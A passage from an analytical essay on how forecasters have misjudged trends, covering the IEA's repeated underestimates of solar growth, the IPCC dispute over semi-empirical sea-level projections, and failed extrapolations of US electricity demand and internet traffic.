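The audits show that the IEA was wrong, but they don't show that extrapolating the exponential trend would have been right. *How predictable is technological progress?* reports that solar energy grew by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013, doubling about every two years, and that at this pace it would supply 20% of the world's energy in 2027. Solar will clearly not reach that share in time. 2027 is a few months away, and in 2025 solar supplied just over 8% of electricity, which is only part of energy use.

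pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011) reports that a scenario in the IEA's 2011 outlook had solar generation rising from 20 TWh in 2009 to 740 TWh in 2035, or 15% a year. An exponential forecast of 42.5% annual growth from the same 20 TWh would have given about 5,800 TWh in 2025, roughly twice the actual figure of about 2,800 TWh. The IEA's scenario must have been too low for 2025 by a factor of at least 3.8, because actual generation that year was already 3.8 times the scenario's figure for 2035.

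The comparison slightly favours the extrapolation, because the 42.5% includes two years of growth that nobody knew about in 2011. Even so, the exponential was closer to the outcome. The sceptics were right that growth would slow, but wrong about when the slowdown would start and how sharp it would be. Growth averaged about 36% a year between 2009 and 2025, and in 2025 generation rose by 27%.

### Why the projections stayed low

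Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Norway, told Energy Monitor that the IEA works out where existing policies lead and doesn't try to predict what will happen. Its main scenario includes the policies that governments have adopted or announced. If governments later do more, the scenario will turn out too low even if the modelling was correct.

This is partly right. Governments often exceed their targets, and a scenario that takes those targets literally will then understate growth. In 2022, for example, China was on course to reach its 2030 target for wind and solar five years early. But Koomey points out that if policy caused the past growth, keeping the same policies should allow some growth to continue. That depends on the policy. Auctioning 10 GW a year produces only 10 GW a year, but a guaranteed price for solar power attracts more installations as panels get cheaper.

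The normative scenarios are a better test because they assume whatever policy the goal requires. In the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040. Additions in 2025, under the policies governments actually had, were only 8% below that peak. Weak policy assumptions can't explain so low a peak, so the modellers must have expected other technologies to contribute more or thought that power grids couldn't absorb more solar.

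Energy models often cap the share of solar and wind to represent the difficulty of running a grid when output depends on the weather. Some also set a floor below which a technology's cost can't fall. Koomey suspects that such caps held down the IEA's figures, but his direct evidence comes from the US Energy Information Administration's model. He recalls that he and his colleagues found three layers of arbitrary limits in it, which prevented wind power from growing even in runs with a high carbon tax. The LUT researchers concluded that the IEA's model seems to include only utility-scale batteries, leaving out those in homes and electric cars. This would make solar power look harder to balance than it is.

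Koomey also notes an inconsistency between the IEA's flat installations and the experience curve. The cost of solar panels has fallen by 20–25% with each doubling of cumulative production. If installations had stayed at about 100 GW a year for two decades, as the main scenario of the time roughly implied, total capacity would have doubled nearly three times from its 2017 level of 305 GW. The cost of panels would have fallen by about half without any increase in annual demand.

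Academic modellers similarly underestimated how fast solar costs would fall. *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of the annual fall in the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020. They came from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and supply most of the emission scenarios that the IPCC reviews. The projected falls averaged 2.6% a year and never exceeded 6%, but the actual cost fell by 15% a year. Over a decade, these three rates compound to falls of 23%, 46% and 80%.

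None of 2,905 projections came near the outcome, which is hard to attribute to bad luck. But the projections aren't independent, since a few teams produce many scenarios each from shared models and data. Creutzig and colleagues (2017), in *The Underestimated Potential of Solar Energy to Mitigate Climate Change*, had already examined why such models kept underestimating solar. They found that rapid technological learning and solar-specific policies had been crucial to its growth.

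Solar costs in newer scenarios still tend to be high. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares scenarios from integrated assessment models with a statistical forecast of what the same amount of solar and wind would cost to build. For solar, 85% of the scenario costs lie above the median forecast, while for wind the scenarios and the forecast agree well. This difference between solar and wind is evidence that modellers are not generally prejudiced against renewables or experience curves. The paper instead attributes the high solar costs to how quickly those costs change, which soon makes the scenarios' starting figures out of date. Some of the scenarios show less renewable capacity in 2040 than the world has today.

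Some critics think the IEA had reasons to want low figures. Hans-Josef Fell, a German campaigner for renewable energy, told Energy Monitor that the bias was "a clear political issue", which he traced to the agency's origins in oil and the interests of some member countries. Oil Change International, a campaign group, says that at least two of one outlook's authors were on secondment from oil companies that kept paying their salaries. If so, that is a conflict of interest worth objecting to, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a solar figure.

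The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Return of Realism in Global Oil Forecasts* makes the opposite accusation, that the IEA began promoting the move away from fossil fuels after the 2015 Paris Agreement. Yet the IEA's outlooks continued to underestimate solar power after 2015, whereas an agency promoting solar would presumably overestimate it.

The political explanation also does not easily explain why forecasters with the opposite interest underestimated solar. The head of SolarPower Europe, the industry's lobby group, admitted to Energy Monitor that "all analysts – including ourselves – underestimated" how fast solar would develop, though she placed the IEA at the conservative end of the range. The agency's mandate may explain why it did worse than others, but something else must explain why nearly everyone erred in the same direction.

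Jesse Scott, of the German think tank Agora Energiewende, gave Energy Monitor a milder explanation that seems more likely. Scott described the IEA's analysts as careful people trained to care about secure supply and "what works rather than what might work in the future". If they had spent time with panel makers, Scott suggested, they would have seen an industry more like mobile phones than power stations. This explanation is based on professional habit as much as institutional structure. Hoekstra similarly says that experts are very conservative in their own field.

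Nobody writing in the early 2000s could be expected to foresee the scale of solar subsidies or of Chinese manufacturing (China alone installed nearly 370 GW in 2025, more than half the world total). This is a good excuse for the first few editions, but a forecaster who misses in the same direction every year has reason to adjust. The 13 consecutive misses are enough to show that the method needed changing. They aren't 13 independent tests, though, since successive editions share staff, models and many of the same future years.

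Poor data doesn't excuse the errors in the later editions either, since by 2013 the growth rate could be calculated from thirty years of records. Analysts did have a reasonable basis for expecting a slowdown. Lafond and colleagues note that professional and academic studies generally assumed solar would slow because its output varies and energy is hard to store. Both problems were real, but neither implied that growth would stop in the year of publication. The assumptions built into the models seem to have contributed most to the error, and the policy rule added to it in the main scenarios. The evidence that political pressure contributed is much weaker.

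### "None of which is a forecast"

The IEA has told its critics that it wasn't forecasting. It said its main 2018 scenario "holds up a mirror to the ambitions of policy makers", as pv magazine's *IEA World Energy Outlook* (2018) reported. The 2025 edition of the *World Energy Outlook* contains multiple scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", according to the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025).

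Pielke accepts the distinction but argues that scenarios, though they need not come true, must be plausible to be useful. A scenario of present policy is meant to show governments where they are heading if they adopt no new policies. If it repeatedly shows solar flattening when solar is about to double, it gives them a false picture of that path.

Many readers also treat the scenarios as forecasts. *Unpacking IEA's World Energy Outlook 2017* (2017), from the Kleinman Center, an energy policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes the main scenario as a "likely" path for world energy. TaiyangNews headlined its article on one scenario *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Corporate Knights' *Flawed forecasts* says that investors and ministers use the scenarios to guide spending and policy. The IEA encourages this trust when it calls the outlook the "most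 authoritative global source of energy analysis and projections", as it did in *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy* (2025).

It is harder to show that the low projections changed anyone's decisions. Teske told Energy Monitor that they had damaged the solar and wind industries and held them back for a decade, because banks rely on the IEA's data. This is plausible, but testing it would require evidence that lenders turned down solar projects because of the outlook. The solar industry still grew about 36% a year in the meantime, and these audits cannot show how fast it would have grown with better projections.

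The scenario defence doesn't apply to everything the IEA publishes. A separate annual report, *Renewables*, contains forecasts for the next five or six years, and the IEA calls them forecasts. Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, followed one of these through three editions. The quantity is the renewable capacity that the world would add between 2022 and 2026:

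| Forecast made in | Additions, 2022–2026 | Change from the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 1,092 GW | |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW | +37% |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW | +28% |

The IEA attributed the last increase, its largest ever, to the energy crisis and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which made governments keener to replace imported fuel. That is a reasonable explanation for part of the increase, but the forecast had also jumped the year before the invasion. In May 2021, *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reported that the IEA had raised its forecast for wind and solar growth by 25% in six months.

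Even the 2022 figure was too low. Additions reached 800 GW in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, so those two years brought about 1,490 GW, almost exactly what the IEA had forecast in 2021 for all five years from 2022 to 2026. Every year set a new record, so 2022 and 2023 must each have exceeded the 280 GW of 2020. That puts the total for 2022–2025 above 2,050 GW, with 2026 still to come. The error was much smaller than in the long-range scenarios, but it was again an underestimate, and this time the IEA had claimed to be forecasting.

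### The 2025 and 2026 outlooks

The 2025 *World Energy Outlook* brought back a Current Policies Scenario, which includes only policies already in force. In this scenario, annual solar additions stall at roughly the 2024 level, averaging 540 GW to 2035. pv magazine reports that the IEA attributes the stall largely to the difficulty of fitting more solar into power grids. In the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts what governments have said they will do, additions average about 650 GW a year. IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA’s 2025 World Energy Outlook* notes that wind and solar have historically grown faster than earlier versions of this scenario projected.

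A forecast that yearly solar additions will stay level implies much more solar power now than it did in 2015, because yearly additions are now so high. Evans and Viisainen (2024), in *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*, found that in the 2024 outlook solar generation quadruples by 2030 and solar becomes the largest source of electricity by 2033. The IEA has plainly accepted that solar will be a major source of power, but it has been much slower to accept that yearly installations may keep growing.

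The 2026 outlook keeps the Stated Policies Scenario, but the clearest current test is the explicit forecast in *Renewables 2026*, which the IEA published in early November. According to WAM's *New IEA forecast sees renewable capacity increase in emerging and developing economies* (2026), the IEA expects almost 4,800 GW of new renewable capacity between 2026 and 2031, nearly 60% more than in the previous six years. That averages 800 GW a year, the same as in 2025. Solarserver's *IEA erwartet Zubau der Photovoltaik bis 2031 um 3.600 Gigawatt* (2026) gives the solar part as about 3,600 GW, or 600 GW a year, compared with 605 GW in 2025, so the forecast for annual solar additions is again flat.

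This time there is a better case for it. Solar additions grew by only about 12% in 2025, and part of that growth came from a rush in China to finish projects before the government replaced fixed prices with competitive auctions mid-year. Installations there slowed in the second half. The IEA expects China's share of renewable growth to fall from over 60% to an average of 53%, while India, Southeast Asia, Africa and the Middle East build more, partly because the Iran war has made imported fuel expensive and unreliable. A levelling-off in China, the largest market, could well offset growth everywhere else.

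The LUT researchers, by contrast, expect the world to be installing 1,000 GW of solar a year sometime between 2025 and 2030, and perhaps 3,000 GW a year during the 2030s. A third possibility is that annual installations keep growing by 12%, as they did in 2025, which would add about 5,500 GW by the end of 2031, 50% more than the IEA forecasts. The world would then install about 760 GW in 2027, compared with roughly 600 GW if the IEA is right, so the figures for the next two years should largely show which path solar is following.

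## Studies of scientific assessments: sea-level rise at the IPCC

The IEA and its critics disagreed partly about the purpose of an outlook. In the dispute over sea level, everyone wanted to know how far the sea would rise by 2100 and had the same measurements. After discussions with the British climate modeller Jonathan Gregory, Rahmstorf (2007), in *A Semi-Empirical Approach to Projecting Future Sea-Level Rise*, fitted a simple relation to a record that the oceanographer John Church had given him. Gregory became one of the method's main critics, and Church led the team that wrote the IPCC's 2013 chapter on sea level, which gave the method's projections low confidence. Access to data can't explain the disagreement, so the dispute is a good case for studying the influence of disciplinary habits.

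### A forecast from one equation

Rahmstorf, a physicist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, began with physical reasoning. When the planet warms, seawater expands and ice melts until the sea settles at a new level, which takes thousands of years. Early in such a slow process, he argued, the sea should rise at a speed roughly proportional to the warming:

dH/dt = a × (T − T₀)

*H* is the global mean sea level, *t* is time, *T* is the global mean temperature and *T*₀ is the temperature at which sea level would not change. Using records from 1880 to 2001, Rahmstorf found that *a* was 3.4 mm per year per °C and that *T*₀ was 0.5 °C below the average for 1951–1980.

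In 1990 the world was about 0.3 °C warmer than that average, or 0.8 °C above T₀, so the equation gives a rise of 2.7 mm a year. If the world then warms steadily by another 3 °C by 2100, the average temperature over the 110 years is 2.3 °C above T₀, and the total rise is 3.4 × 2.3 × 110, or about 860 mm (86 cm).

Rahmstorf applied the equation to the IPCC's own temperature scenarios, which range from 1.4 to 5.8 °C of warming between 1990 and 2100. This gave a sea-level rise of 55 to 125 cm, or 50 to 140 cm including the statistical error of the fit.

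He compared the method to tide tables. The moon and sun cause the tides, but calculating the tide at a given harbour from first principles is so complex that a relation fitted to past tides does better. He also acknowledged that small glaciers might disappear and stop contributing to sea-level rise, while the big ice sheets might respond more strongly than before, and he couldn't say which error would be larger.

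The approach had precedents. A database of projections in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) begins with a semi-empirical estimate from 1982, a linear trend that gave a rise of 40 to 60 cm between 1980 and 2050. But by 2007 most specialists were adding up the contributions of separate processes. Rahmstorf's method appealed to at least one outsider, Martin Vermeer, a geodesist in Helsinki who became his co-author. "What seduced me was the simplicity", Vermeer wrote on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2010).

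### The IPCC's range in 2007

The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm from 1990 to the 2090s. Rahmstorf's paper came out too late for inclusion, although the IPCC's writing team had seen some of the new work on rough estimates. The team added up the expansion of seawater, the melting of glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets. It assumed ice would keep flowing into the sea from Greenland and Antarctica at about the recent rate, and left out any future acceleration because the ice-sheet models couldn't represent it.

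Rahmstorf (2010), in *A new view on sea level rise*, pointed out that under the IPCC's central projection for a moderately pessimistic emissions scenario, the sea would rise no faster over the next century than it was rising already, despite about 3 °C of warming. The projected rise was 35 cm, an average of 3.3 mm a year, while satellites had already measured 3.4 mm a year.

The IPCC's models showed sea-level rise speeding up, but they started too low, with an average of 1.9 mm a year for the years that satellites had covered. The error therefore arose differently from the similar one in the IEA's solar projections, which were flat. For the same scenario, Vermeer and Rahmstorf's revised semi-empirical model, published in 2009, gave a rise of 114 cm by 2095, more than three times the IPCC's figure.

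### The statistical objections

Two groups of critics replied to Rahmstorf in *Science* within months. Holgate, Jevrejeva and colleagues (2007), in *Comment on "A semi-empirical approach to projecting future sea-level rise"*, reported finding "no such linear relationship". They also argued that the equation could not predict one half of the record from the other.

Rahmstorf's *Response to Comments* (2007) included his own version of this test. The equation, fitted only to data from 1880 to 1940, predicted sea level through 2000 to within 2 cm. He said his critics got a different result because they removed the trend from each half of the data separately, which discards the acceleration the equation is meant to explain. This is a good answer, but the test covers a period in which the world warmed by well under 1 °C, so it can't show how the sea responds to 3 °C or 5 °C.

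The other group, Torben Schmith, Søren Johansen and Peter Thejll, raised the harder problem that any two series that rise over a century will correlate. The price of bread has risen along with the sea, for example, but nobody thinks one drives the other. Standard significance tests assume that the errors around the fitted line are roughly independent. With trending data, the errors can stay on one side of the line for decades, so the tests make weak evidence look strong.

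Smoothing makes this worse, because Rahmstorf had smoothed the records over 15 years, leaving only about eight independent points in 122 years of data. He conceded that 15-year bins would have been more consistent than the five-year ones he had used, and showed that the correlation held with them. It also held when he removed the trends, though it fell to 0.7. But the detrended fit raised the projections for 2100 by about a third and increased their statistical error by up to three times. Since a defensible change of method shifts the forecast this much, the forecast is less certain than its published range suggests.

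Rahmstorf's main defence was that he had started with a physical expectation rather than searching for a correlation. The data could have refuted that expectation if the sea had not risen faster as the world warmed. This makes a coincidence less likely, but it doesn't make the estimate of the coefficient, which determines the forecast, any more precise.

In *The statistical relation of sea-level and temperature revisited* (2013), the economists Grassi, Hillebrand and Ventosa-Santaulària refitted Rahmstorf's data with a model that allows valid tests on trending series, which their field has dealt with for decades. Their coefficient, 4.6 mm a year per °C, was larger than his. To see how easily chance could produce it, they simulated 10,000 histories in which temperature had no effect on sea level, and 756 gave a coefficient at least as large, a probability of 7.6%. Rahmstorf had reported a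 probability of less than one in ten million for his correlation.

The economists' 90% interval for 2100 ran from 15 to 150 cm, with a middle estimate of 80 cm. The same method gave 40 cm when temperature was left out. So their work supports Rahmstorf's central estimate reasonably well, but not his claim that very low values were implausible.

### The physical objections

By 2010, several semi-empirical studies were projecting one to two metres of sea-level rise by 2100. In *A sea of uncertainty*, Lowe and Gregory (2010), both of the UK Met Office, which builds process-based models, examined what could cause a rise that large. They calculated that melting every glacier outside Greenland and Antarctica would add only about 40 cm, and that the ocean absorbs heat too slowly for thermal expansion to account for the rest. The remainder would have to come from the ice sheets, but these had contributed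 little before the 1990s, so a relation fitted to the twentieth century could contain almost no information about them.

They also noticed that the known contributions to past sea-level rise might add up to less than the measured total. A semi-empirical model attributes the shortfall to something that grows with warming. This could be right, but nobody had identified the cause.

Rahmstorf replied with his own calculation. He subtracted the 23 cm that the IPCC attributed to expansion from the 114 cm he expected by 2095, which left 91 cm for melting ice. He used a newer estimate that glaciers held enough ice to raise sea level by 60 cm, so they could supply 40 cm by losing two-thirds of it. The ice sheets would then need to add about 50 cm by losing less than 1% of their mass. He argued that the world would not run out of ice to melt, because colder ice on the ice sheets begins to melt as glaciers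 shrink.

This shows that 114 cm was possible but not that it was likely, because 50 cm in a century is more than three times the 15 cm a century that Lowe and Gregory gave for the ice sheets at the time. Rahmstorf accepted that there was "no way to ensure" that the historical relation would continue.

His 2007 paper contained some evidence that the equation might not hold. He had tested it on a climate model that simulated only the expansion of seawater, fitting it to the model's output up to 2000 and using it to predict the model's sea level up to 2100. The prediction was good until about 2075, but by 2100 it gave a rise of 51 cm when the model's sea had risen by 39 cm, an overestimate of nearly a third. A single run of a simplified model proves little about real ice, but the error was in the direction that the critics expected.

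### "Low confidence" in 2013

According to Yale Climate Connections, the IPCC's next report noted that many semi-empirical projections were higher than process-based ones, by up to a factor of two, but found "no consensus in the scientific community about their reliability".

Under the IPCC's rating rules, such disagreement lowers confidence. Church and colleagues rated the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then derived a level of confidence from the two. This is a sensible way to tell governments what experts think, but it means that critics can lower a forecast's confidence rating by disagreeing with it, even if they turn out to be wrong.

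RealClimate (2009) showed that three competing semi-empirical models reduce to the same equation over short periods and small temperature changes, yet their projections differed. One team, led by Mark Siddall, retracted its paper in 2010 after finding errors in it. The IPCC's 2013 chapter found no evidence that faster ice flow explained why the semi-empirical projections were higher. This faster flow had contributed little to sea-level rise during the years used to fit the models, and recent changes in it weren't clearly linked to global temperature.

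Disciplinary habit probably contributed too. The IPCC's published comments show that when a reviewer of the chapter's first draft argued from the past record, the authors replied that "observations offer no way of projecting future change". Taken literally, that rules out all semi-empirical models and trend extrapolations. But it was one line in 91 pages of replies, written to a reviewer who thought sea-level rise was not accelerating, and the same team evaluated the semi-empirical literature at length.

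The two sides also overlapped. Svetlana Jevrejeva signed the 2007 comment that found no linear relationship, but by 2010 she was publishing semi-empirical projections. She and Gregory were both lead authors of the 2013 chapter. Rahmstorf, a physicist, used a statistical shortcut, and some of his toughest critics were statisticians who objected to how he had used it. Lowe and Gregory asked Rahmstorf for a better account of the mechanism, as meteorologists had asked Callendar, but the statistical objections would have been just as strong if everyone had accepted the mechanism.

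### How the projections converged

The IPCC raised its projections in 2013, although the projected warming was similar to that in its 2007 report, because it now included some faster ice flow and had better models of expansion and melting. It raised them again in 2021. Semi-empirical projections have fallen since 2007. In 2016 Robert Kopp and colleagues fitted a new model to about two thousand years of reconstructed sea levels, a far longer record than Rahmstorf's, and obtained results close to the IPCC's.

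| Published | Method | Emissions | Rise by about 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Process-based | Highest scenario | 26–59 cm, without faster ice flow |
| 2007 | Semi-empirical | All scenarios | 55–125 cm |
| 2009 | Semi-empirical | Moderately high | 124 cm (central estimate) |
| 2013 | Process-based | Highest scenario | 52–98 cm |
| 2016 | Semi-empirical | Highest scenario | 52–131 cm |
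| 2021 | Process-based | Highest scenario | 63–101 cm |

Comparisons between rows are rough because the ranges have different starting years and definitions. Even so, the gap has mostly closed, partly because the process-based range rose substantially. The top of the IPCC's 2007 range is below the bottom of its 2021 range for the highest-emissions scenario.

Researchers also found a more modest use for the semi-empirical method. *Coastal flood implications of 1.5 °C, 2.0 °C, and 2.5 °C* (2017) describes projections built from separate processes and uses Kopp's semi-empirical model to check whether they fit the historical relation between temperature and sea level. Flood planners need local figures, which a semi-empirical model can't produce.

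The original equation is still in use. *Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Predictions of Non-Gaussian Systems* (2024) builds on the 3.4 mm coefficient and cites an estimate of 42 cm by 2100, for 1.33 °C of warming, as consistent with the IPCC's. In the early 2020s the world was about 1 °C warmer than in 1951–1980, so the equation gives a rise of roughly 5 mm a year, slightly more than the 4.5 mm or so that satellites show. This is a fairly good result for a line fitted to data that ended in 2001.

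The upper end of projected sea-level rise remains in dispute. The IPCC's 2021 report could not rule out a rise approaching two metres by 2100 under very high emissions, because the ice sheets were too poorly understood. Its 2007 report gave no upper bound for the same reason.

### Why assessors held back

In *The rapid disintegration of projections*, O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012) used interviews with scientists and IPCC documents to study the panel's 2007 decision not to estimate how fast the West Antarctic ice sheet might disintegrate. The ice sheet holds enough ice to raise the sea by several metres. The IPCC's 2001 report had treated it as stable for the coming century and given an upper limit for how fast it might disintegrate later. Satellites then showed parts of it changing much faster than the models allowed. The scientists writing the 2007 report stopped trusting the models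 and had nothing to replace them with, so they gave no figure for either period.

The IPCC authors whom O'Reilly and colleagues interviewed agreed that the new data were the main reason. But the way the IPCC organised the work made the uncertainty seem greater. It had brought in new writing teams and rearranged the chapters, and different teams handled similar problems differently. Those assessing climate sensitivity (the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) reported the whole spread of estimates. The working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in it, although it too wrote that there was "no generally agreed basis for projection" (IPCC 2007). The working group on physical science did not give such a range.

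This case is better evidence for institutional effects than most, because the teams belonged to one organisation and could read the same papers. But it is a single case and relies on what participants said afterwards. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the committee pressed its members to agree. O'Reilly and colleagues say that many more cases would be needed to judge which approach works better.

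Judith Curry, a climatologist who often criticises the IPCC for overstating its certainty, reprinted long extracts from the study on her blog in *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry 2012). She has little in common politically with the researchers who wrote the study, but she too saw no misconduct. She wanted the IPCC to print the full range of plausible estimates, including semi-empirical ones.

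In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues offer a more general explanation, which they call "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Groups writing assessments may do this more than individuals.

Brysse and colleagues rely partly on earlier audits of climate projections. One found that the sea had risen by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006, whereas the IPCC's 2001 report had predicted less than 2 mm. They also interviewed ozone and ice-sheet scientists between 2008 and 2011. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told them that scientists' best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than the published ones. The researchers also use newspaper reports and published histories to recount NASA's 1992 warning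 of a possible ozone hole over the Arctic. A mild end to the winter prevented the hole, newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said there would be no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell".

The interviews show that some scientists feared overstatement more than understatement, but the evidence for a general bias toward understatement is weaker. The audits are few, overlap in their data and cover short periods, and Rahmstorf led one. Another, by Pielke, found that the IPCC's first report had predicted too much warming and too much sea-level rise. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that each error may have several causes.

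The low sea-level projections may also have another explanation. If assessors leave out whatever they can't model, and the missing processes mostly add water to the sea, the total will be too low even if nobody is trying to avoid sounding dramatic. A test could compare how much evidence assessors require before including processes that make a projection less alarming and processes that make it more alarming. If they accept weaker evidence for the less alarming ones, Brysse and colleagues are right. Brysse and colleagues don't report such a test.

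### The certainty trough

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie gave a different account of who doubts a technology in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The people who built the guidance systems knew their weaknesses and had some doubts. Officials who relied on the systems but hadn't built them had the fewest doubts, and people committed to a rival weapon had the most. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because doubt is lowest among people at a middle distance from the work.

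The scheme fits parts of the sea-level case. The modellers who produced the range of 18 to 59 cm knew what it left out and said so beneath the table. According to O'Reilly and colleagues, many readers paid more attention to the numbers than to the warning. Process modellers, who were committed to a rival method, were among the strongest doubters of semi-empirical projections. But nobody has measured doubt across these groups, and Jevrejeva's change of approach doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Myanna Lahsen, who did fieldwork among climate modellers, argued in 2005 that producers can become too attached to their models to see the faults.

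### Whether the caution was a mistake

The IPCC's low rating of semi-empirical models in 2013 was reasonable. The models had matched past sea-level rise, but only over less than 1 °C of warming and with very few independent data points, and the method had overshot in Rahmstorf's own test. Process-based models had meanwhile become much better at reproducing the observed rise. Semi-empirical projections later fell, which suggests that the highest ones did deserve doubt. Rahmstorf thought that discounting the whole approach was too conservative, and his objection was reasonable for the lower part of his range, which the IPCC's own figures had reached by 2013.

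Institutions with different duties from the IPCC's used the projections sooner. Rahmstorf lists a 2009 Dutch study of high-end scenarios for flood protection among the assessments that had recognised the new results. To plan flood protection, the Dutch only needed to believe that a one-metre rise was possible. Lowe and Gregory, however, point out that building for a two-metre rise could waste a lot of money if the sea rises by half a metre, and they recommend keeping several options open.

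The 2007 range is harder to defend. The IPCC had good reason not to guess how fast the ice would flow, and some of the glaciers that had sped up in the 1990s did later slow down. But since 1990 the sea had followed the very top of the IPCC's previous range, a clear sign that the process-based totals were too low. The IPCC considered presenting its figures as a probable lower bound, which would have required no new science. Instead it printed a range with an upper end of 59 cm. A coastal engineer who looked only at the table could easily have taken that for the worst case, although the IPCC had written that it knew too little to give an upper bound.

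## Comparison cases: extrapolations that were believed and failed

Callendar's critics, the IEA and the IPCC each gave a rising trend less weight than it turned out to deserve. But people have also trusted extrapolations that failed, sometimes with serious consequences.

### Electricity demand growing at 7% a year

For about 25 years after the Second World War, US electricity demand grew by a steady 7% a year, doubling every decade. Bigger power stations made electricity cheaper, and cheaper electricity encouraged people to use more, which justified still bigger stations. Charles Komanoff, an energy consultant, told the Los Angeles Times (1988) that the industry called this "the benign cycle".

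Power stations take years to plan and build, so electricity companies had to order them based on forecasts. *The Uncertain Financial and Economic Future* (1984), a chapter of a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, says that in the early 1970s most companies forecast demand simply by extending the trend line, without allowing for economic growth or the price of electricity. *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983), a report by the US Energy Information Administration, records that between 1966 and 1972 the industry's regional councils forecast that peak demand would grow by about 7% a year or more. Companies planned to roughly double their generating capacity in ten years, and in 1973 alone they ordered 41 nuclear reactors.

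The government extrapolated too. Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us?*, reviewed decades of forecasts of US energy use in 2000. The last official forecast before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, by Dupree and West, assumed that total energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, as it had for two decades. It gave 201 exajoules (EJ) for 2000, nearly twice the actual 103 EJ. (An exajoule is a million trillion joules.)

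The embargo raised the price of fuel and therefore of electricity, and the economy slowed. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.1% a year in 1960–72 to 2.6% in 1973–82. Demand doubles in ten years at 7.1% growth but rises only 29% at 2.6%, so a company that had prepared for the old rate would have about 50% more capacity than it needed.

Companies had cancelled 100 reactors by the end of 1982, or 45% of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered, after spending about $10 billion on them. They cited lower demand forecasts for 52 of the 100. The failed extrapolation was only one cause. Companies also cited changing safety rules and trouble raising money, and the cost of building a nuclear plant had risen more than fivefold. Even with these cancellations, the industry overbuilt. Its reserve margin, the spare capacity above peak demand, rose from about 21% in 1973 to a high of about 37%.

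Forecasters were also slow to correct the error. Nelson, Peck and Uhler (1989), in *The NERC Fan in Retrospect and Lessons for the Future*, note that the industry's reliability council had published a forecast every year since 1974, lowering the growth rate each time, and had still been too high. The forecasters kept expecting growth closer to the old rate. Hoekstra's solar graph shows the same pattern in reverse. A review by National Economic Research Associates, a consultancy, suggests that the electricity forecasters either thought the higher prices were temporary or underestimated how much customers would respond to them.

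More elaborate methods did little better, as the forecasts of total energy use that Craig and colleagues collected show:

| Forecast | Method | US energy use in 2000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resources for the Future, 1963 | Trends by sector, adjusted by judgement | 141 EJ |
| Dupree and West, 1972 | Constant percentage growth | 201 EJ |
| Dupree, 1975 | The same, revised for higher prices and new policies | 172 EJ |
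| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | Statistical model of prices and income | 168 EJ |
| Actual | | 103 EJ |

Hudson and Jorgenson were about right on oil and electricity prices in 2000 but overestimated energy use by more than 60%. The 1963 study was almost exactly right about 1980, but only because its underestimate of growth before the embargo offset its overestimate afterwards.

The physicist Amory Lovins came closest. His scenario, designed to show that the country could manage with much less energy, was almost exactly right about total use in 2000. But he expected use to be falling by then, when it was rising, and he expected far more renewable energy than there was. Craig and colleagues reprint a survey that asked nearly 200 energy experts to grade a dozen studies from the 1970s. Experts who favoured growth and nuclear power gave the quality of Lovins's analysis an E, the lowest grade, while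 those who favoured conservation gave it an A−. Both groups considered it highly influential. The survey is good evidence that experts' opinions about energy policy affected which forecasts they found technically sound, or that their technical judgments affected their opinions about policy.

### Could anyone have known?

Before 1973 the case against the trend was reasonable but incomplete. Electricity prices had fallen in real terms for twenty years but started to rise around 1970, so one part of the benign cycle no longer held. Some of the extrapolations also had obvious limits. In the 1960s the engineer Chauncey Starr extrapolated the share of US energy used to make electricity, which was growing by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% in 2000 (the actual share was 33%). At the same rate, it would have reached 100% by 2027. Still, a sceptic in 1970 could say only that growth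 had to slow at some point, and could not have been expected to name the year.

By the late 1970s sceptics had better arguments. The California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so that source of growth was almost used up, and correctly concluded that electricity demand would grow more slowly. Its analysis contributed to state and later federal efficiency laws, and companies cancelled many planned power stations. This simple process-based forecast did better than the trend because it took account of what people used electricity for. Hans Landsberg, who had led the 1963 study, also warned in Resources (1975) against relying on past relationships "of which the inherent logic is not understood".

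### Internet traffic doubling every 100 days

In the late 1990s, people in the telecommunications business often said that internet traffic doubled every three months, or every 100 days. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that in 1999 "data traffic was doubling every 90 days".

The popular claim that Internet traffic was doubling every 100 days implies growth by a factor of about 12.6 (2^3.65) a year. Coffman and Odlyzko (1998), in *The size and growth rate of the Internet*, estimated that traffic was only doubling each year. Over three years, traffic would grow about 2,000-fold at the claimed rate, compared with eightfold at the estimated rate.

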